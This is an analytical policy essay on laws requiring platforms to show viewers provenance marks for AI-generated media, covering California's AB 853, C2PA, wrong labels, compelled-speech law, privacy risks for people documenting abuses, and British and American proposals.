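The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, which sponsored AB 853, was the main group behind California's platform duties. California Senate Rules Committee's *California AI Transparency Act* (2025) records the group's argument that people are losing the ability to tell authentic media from synthetic and need tools to do it. Consumer Reports supported the bill, as did Truepic, which sells image-verification technology and so had a commercial interest in the outcome. Buffy Wicks, the bill's author, wanted platforms and recording devices to give people more information about where content comes from. The Assembly had passed an earlier version of the bill by 58 votes to 2.

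Supporters of a legal requirement can point to promises that platforms did not keep. In October 2025, five platforms labelled only a third of Indicator's test posts. In September 2026, four platforms labelled 61% of a different set, which a company could cite as evidence that voluntary labelling is working. But this progress came as Europe's legal duties took effect and California's approached, and nobody can tell how much of it would have happened without them.

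A second argument for a law is that companies have a weak incentive to act alone. Suppose a picture passes through three services before it reaches a viewer, and each keeps the mark 70% of the time. The mark survives all three in 34% of cases. If one company always keeps the mark, the figure rises only to 49%, and many of the people who benefit are using a competitor's app. A company that adds a visible label may also lose engagement, as the Copenhagen experiments suggest. A law removes much of this disadvantage by applying the same requirement to every large competitor.

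A provenance check that viewers must open a panel to see is a poor substitute for one at the point of display, because people who are sure they can spot a fake have no reason to open the panel. Consumer Reports' *California Governor signs key artificial intelligence transparency bill into law* (2025) points to research suggesting that consumers struggle to recognise deepfake videos and overestimate their ability to do so.

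The case for a display duty is weaker for some of the harms that supporters cite. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California AI Transparency Act* (2025) lists nonconsensual deepfake pornography, scams, damage to reputations and election disinformation. Such pornography hurts its victim even if every viewer knows it is fake. Consumer Reports also worries about scammers who clone voices, and found that most of the six cloning products it assessed had no meaningful safeguards. When a scammer uses a cloned voice on a live phone call, there is no file to check or post to label. A display duty would help most with public posts, such as a fabricated news picture or a fake celebrity endorsement.

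### False confidence and wrong labels

Labelling some AI content can make the rest look more authentic. A legal mandate could strengthen this effect if viewers assumed that the government was making platforms catch all AI content. *Deepfakes and the Art of the Possible*, from the technology policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, argues that labels are unlikely to be enough in the long term because some models will never add a watermark, even if every mainstream service does.

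WITNESS argues instead that if some AI content carries a mark and similar content doesn't, the public will learn that marks are unreliable. Partial labelling may therefore lead some viewers to trust unlabelled pictures too much and others to ignore labels.

Both problems exist already, because platforms label part of what they host. A mandate can reduce them by raising coverage. Based on the German experiment's figures, and assuming the spillover stays constant, raising the labelled share of AI images from one third to two thirds would triple the average fall in their perceived authenticity, from 0.018 to 0.055. But a law mainly raises coverage among people who obey it, and someone planning to deceive will still remove the marks.

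The risk of wrong labels on genuine photographs depends on which method the law makes platforms rely on. At the error rates researchers measured in 2026, most of a classifier's labels would be wrong in a feed where one picture in 50 was synthetic. A law that penalized platforms for missing fakes but not for mislabeling genuine photographs would encourage them to accept those errors. Signed records cause far fewer errors, though an accurate record of a small AI edit can still produce a misleading label. The law should require wording that distinguishes edited from generated content, as the EU's icons do, and give uploaders a quick way to challenge a notice. Leaving classifiers out of the duty would also help.

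### Compelled speech in the United States

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies publish a message as well as its power to silence them, but courts allow some exceptions. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a case about a lawyer's advertisements, the Supreme Court let states require "purely factual and uncontroversial" information in commercial advertising if the requirement reasonably serves to prevent deception and is not unduly burdensome. A provenance notice would probably pass that test.

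Platforms would argue that the test doesn't apply, because most posts are not advertisements. They could cite *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court treated curating a social feed as expression that the First Amendment protects. They could also cite *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), in which a federal appeals court sided with X against a California law that made platforms report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The court found that the law probably compelled companies to take positions on controversial subjects.

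A notice that reads "This file's signed record names OpenAI's generator" states only a fact, which anyone with the file can confirm. A notice that reads "Suspected AI" is the platform's own guess, and a company that has to publish guesses it doubts has a much better case against the requirement. An order to label posts "misleading" would probably be the hardest to defend, and a duty to keep the mark would probably be the easiest, since it adds no message to the screen. The constitutional argument therefore supports the same design as the argument about wrong labels.

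### People who document abuses

The privacy objection is serious because some of the people who raise it support transparency rules. Masnick (2026), who writes for the technology site Techdirt, quotes a scenario from a WITNESS report on C2PA. A documentary filmmaker's production software adds her account details to every file she exports, and the setting that disables this is in an advanced panel she has never opened. She films managers confronting workers who are organising, and sends the clip anonymously to a press freedom organisation abroad. The file contains her name, although she used no AI.

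A rule against stripping could make her situation worse. Platforms that carelessly discard metadata today also discard names that people never meant to publish.

WITNESS also warns in its report that a government could, without any change to C2PA's specification, require journalists to register their identity before their work can carry verified credentials. Masnick thinks identity requirements are almost inevitable once provenance is compulsory. WITNESS thinks the more likely danger in the near term is that a well-intentioned regulator will require credentials without understanding what they can reveal. Kaye and Dixon (2025), in *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*, a review for the World Privacy Forum, examine C2PA's connections to identity systems and outside databases. Paquin (2025), in *Where are you from*, adds that signing all images and videos could expose newsrooms trying to protect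 journalists or sources.

Part of the answer is to separate proof of capture from proof of identity. Gregory credits Apple with a design that doesn't tie trust in an image to the photographer's identity. Google's single-use certificates serve the same purpose. C2PA's format lets a later signer remove a statement from an earlier manifest and record the removal, so a platform could delete a name and keep the record of the camera. Paquin suggests zero-knowledge proofs for cases the current format handles badly.

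The WITNESS report points out that even with names removed, locations, times and device details across months of published work can reveal a photographer's movements, though no single file does. Checking a file can also leave a record of who looked at it, unless the platform checks once at upload or the phone runs the check itself. The statute has to include these protections. WITNESS's *Reclaiming Trust Together* (2026) quotes the standard "authenticity infrastructure cannot become surveillance infrastructure," which Mahsa Alimardani set for a room of specialists.

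### One standard and the cost of compliance

Trade associations including TechNet, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Consumer Technology Association opposed AB 853. The Consumer Technology Association argued that the bill would legislate "before the tools for compliance are widely available", and mentioned its own standard for labelling AI media. California Civil Liberties Advocacy and the Recording Industry Association of America also opposed the bill, though the latter supported the 2026 rewrite.

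The complaint about timing was reasonable in 2025, but it is weaker now that dozens of products have passed C2PA's tests and several large platforms read its manifests. The remaining worry is whether the standard is good enough to write into law. Golaszewski and colleagues found that conforming tools could contradict one another about the same file. Their group included a researcher from the National Security Agency, which had published advice on Content Credentials in 2025. A mandate would make these flaws more serious because forgers would gain more by exploiting them.

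If the law depends on one format, that format's makers also gain influence over what the law requires. WITNESS's *Embedding Human Rights in Technical Standards* describes C2PA as a coalition of mainly technology and news companies, and calls for civil society to help write such standards and for oversight after they are published. California's test of a recognised standard probably excludes both SynthID and Apple's reference images, although they are more robust in some respects than an ordinary manifest. A better law would set out what a mark must do, such as survive compression and let anyone verify it, and allow a regulator to add formats that qualify. The regulator would have to review the list of formats regularly.

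The public cost of enforcement seems small. California's Department of Justice estimated the cost of AB 853 at about $1 million or less, including two deputy attorneys general, an analyst and a legal secretary. Companies can validate signatures cheaply with free software, but reading watermarks costs more. Sending a 15-kilobyte manifest with every 150-kilobyte picture in a feed would also make users download 10% more data, though a platform could keep each manifest on its server and send it only when someone opened it.

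A threshold such as California's two million monthly users exempts most small services, but it also lets them strip marks that larger services could otherwise read. Small services could have a narrower duty to pass on a file's provenance record whenever they don't alter the file.

Open-source developers have a different concern. California's rule requires an AI provider to end the licence of anyone who disables the marking, and GitHub, Mozilla, Hugging Face and Black Forest Labs objected to it because they consider it incompatible with open-source licensing. The Software Freedom Conservancy, a free-software charity, replies that none of the AI systems the rule would reach is truly open source, and that existing licences can accommodate such obligations. WITNESS supports this reply. The GPL, one of the best-known open-source licences, already ends the rights of people who break its terms.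 Whether the systems are truly open source is partly a matter of definition, and a small team that shares a model's weights faces the same work whether or not its licence counts as open source.

### A limited duty that could answer the objections

The objections support a display duty limited to verifiable records. Large platforms would validate any recognised mark at upload, including whether the signer's certificate was still valid, and preserve or renew the record in the copies they serve. They would then show a short notice naming the camera or generator, which viewers could tap for details, without identifying the uploader. They would not have to guess about unmarked files. In encrypted chats, the app on the recipient's phone would do the same for manifests without reporting to anyone else.

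Apple and Google could supply the check as a shared system function, so small apps would not have to build their own. Requiring the two companies to scan everything on the screen would add a large privacy risk, and it would mainly catch watermarks that apps had failed to read.

A duty to check for provenance marks at the point of display would not catch unmarked fakes, and it is unproven whether the notices would change what people believe in a real feed. A law should therefore make large platforms publish their coverage and test different notices on random groups of users, and require the legislature to review the results after a few years. If the notices make unmarked fakes more convincing without helping people recognise marked ones, the legislature should require platforms only to preserve marks and show them on request.

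### Proposals in Britain and Washington

Britain has considered requiring labels on AI content but has not proposed it. Reuters' *UK to examine labelling AI content among wider copyright reforms* (2026) reported in March that the government would consider such a requirement to protect consumers from disinformation and deepfakes. The ministerial statement behind that report, UK Parliament's *Copyright and AI Progress* (2026), made the narrower commitment that a taskforce would propose "best practice" for labelling and publish an interim report in the autumn.

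On 13 October Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the House of Commons culture and media committee, wrote to ministers to ask how far they had got in setting up the taskforce and whether they still expected the report that autumn. She asked for an answer by 30 October (House of Commons, *AI and copyright*, 2026). Neither an answer nor the interim report seems to have appeared by early December.

Some MPs and young people want a firmer rule. A motion published by UK Parliament (2026), which MPs were signing in June, calls for a law requiring labels on AI content across all online platforms. Illingworth (2026), in *The UK Government Asked 14,000 Children About AI. It Ignored Their Answer*, reports that compulsory labelling was young people's most consistent practical demand at seven events the government held, and that the government's response does not mention it. The title is slightly misleading,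 because the demand came from the events and not from the 14,000 children who answered the written consultation.

Ministers then rejected a ban on deepfakes of politicians. Mortimer (2026), in *Ministers Reject Ban on AI Deepfakes of Politicians*, reported on 1 December that the government had told the House of Lords there was no "reliable" way to tell what is real. One case behind the demand for a ban was a video that falsely showed the Conservative MP George Freeman defecting to Reform UK. Police told him the video didn't meet the legal test for a crime.

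The government's reason is a fair objection to a criminal offence that depends on proving that AI made a video. It is a much weaker objection to a display duty, which would only require a platform to report what a valid mark records. No one needed a detector to show that Freeman's defection was false, since he could say so himself. A display duty would have warned viewers of that video only if its generator had marked it and the mark had survived.

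The United States seems to have no federal duty to show provenance to viewers. The closest proposal is the COPIED Act, which Senators Maria Cantwell, Marsha Blackburn and Martin Heinrich introduced in 2024 and again in 2025. It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology develop standards for provenance and watermarks, and would prohibit tampering with provenance information. Of the four designs, it most resembles the first, a duty to keep the mark intact. The bill will lapse when the current session ends in early January 2027, days after California's platform duties begin, unless Congress passes it first.

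WITNESS accepts that transparency rules could be federal. It argued in *Push for Deregulation of AI Makes a Concerning Appearance*, a response to an attempt to restrict state AI laws through a budget bill, that states should be free to make their own rules until federal ones exist. Its *News and Events* describes continuing work with American policymakers on legislation that would also protect people's privacy. If Congress replaced state laws, including California's, with a rule that only required marks to be kept, files would keep their records, but platforms could go back to showing viewers nothing.
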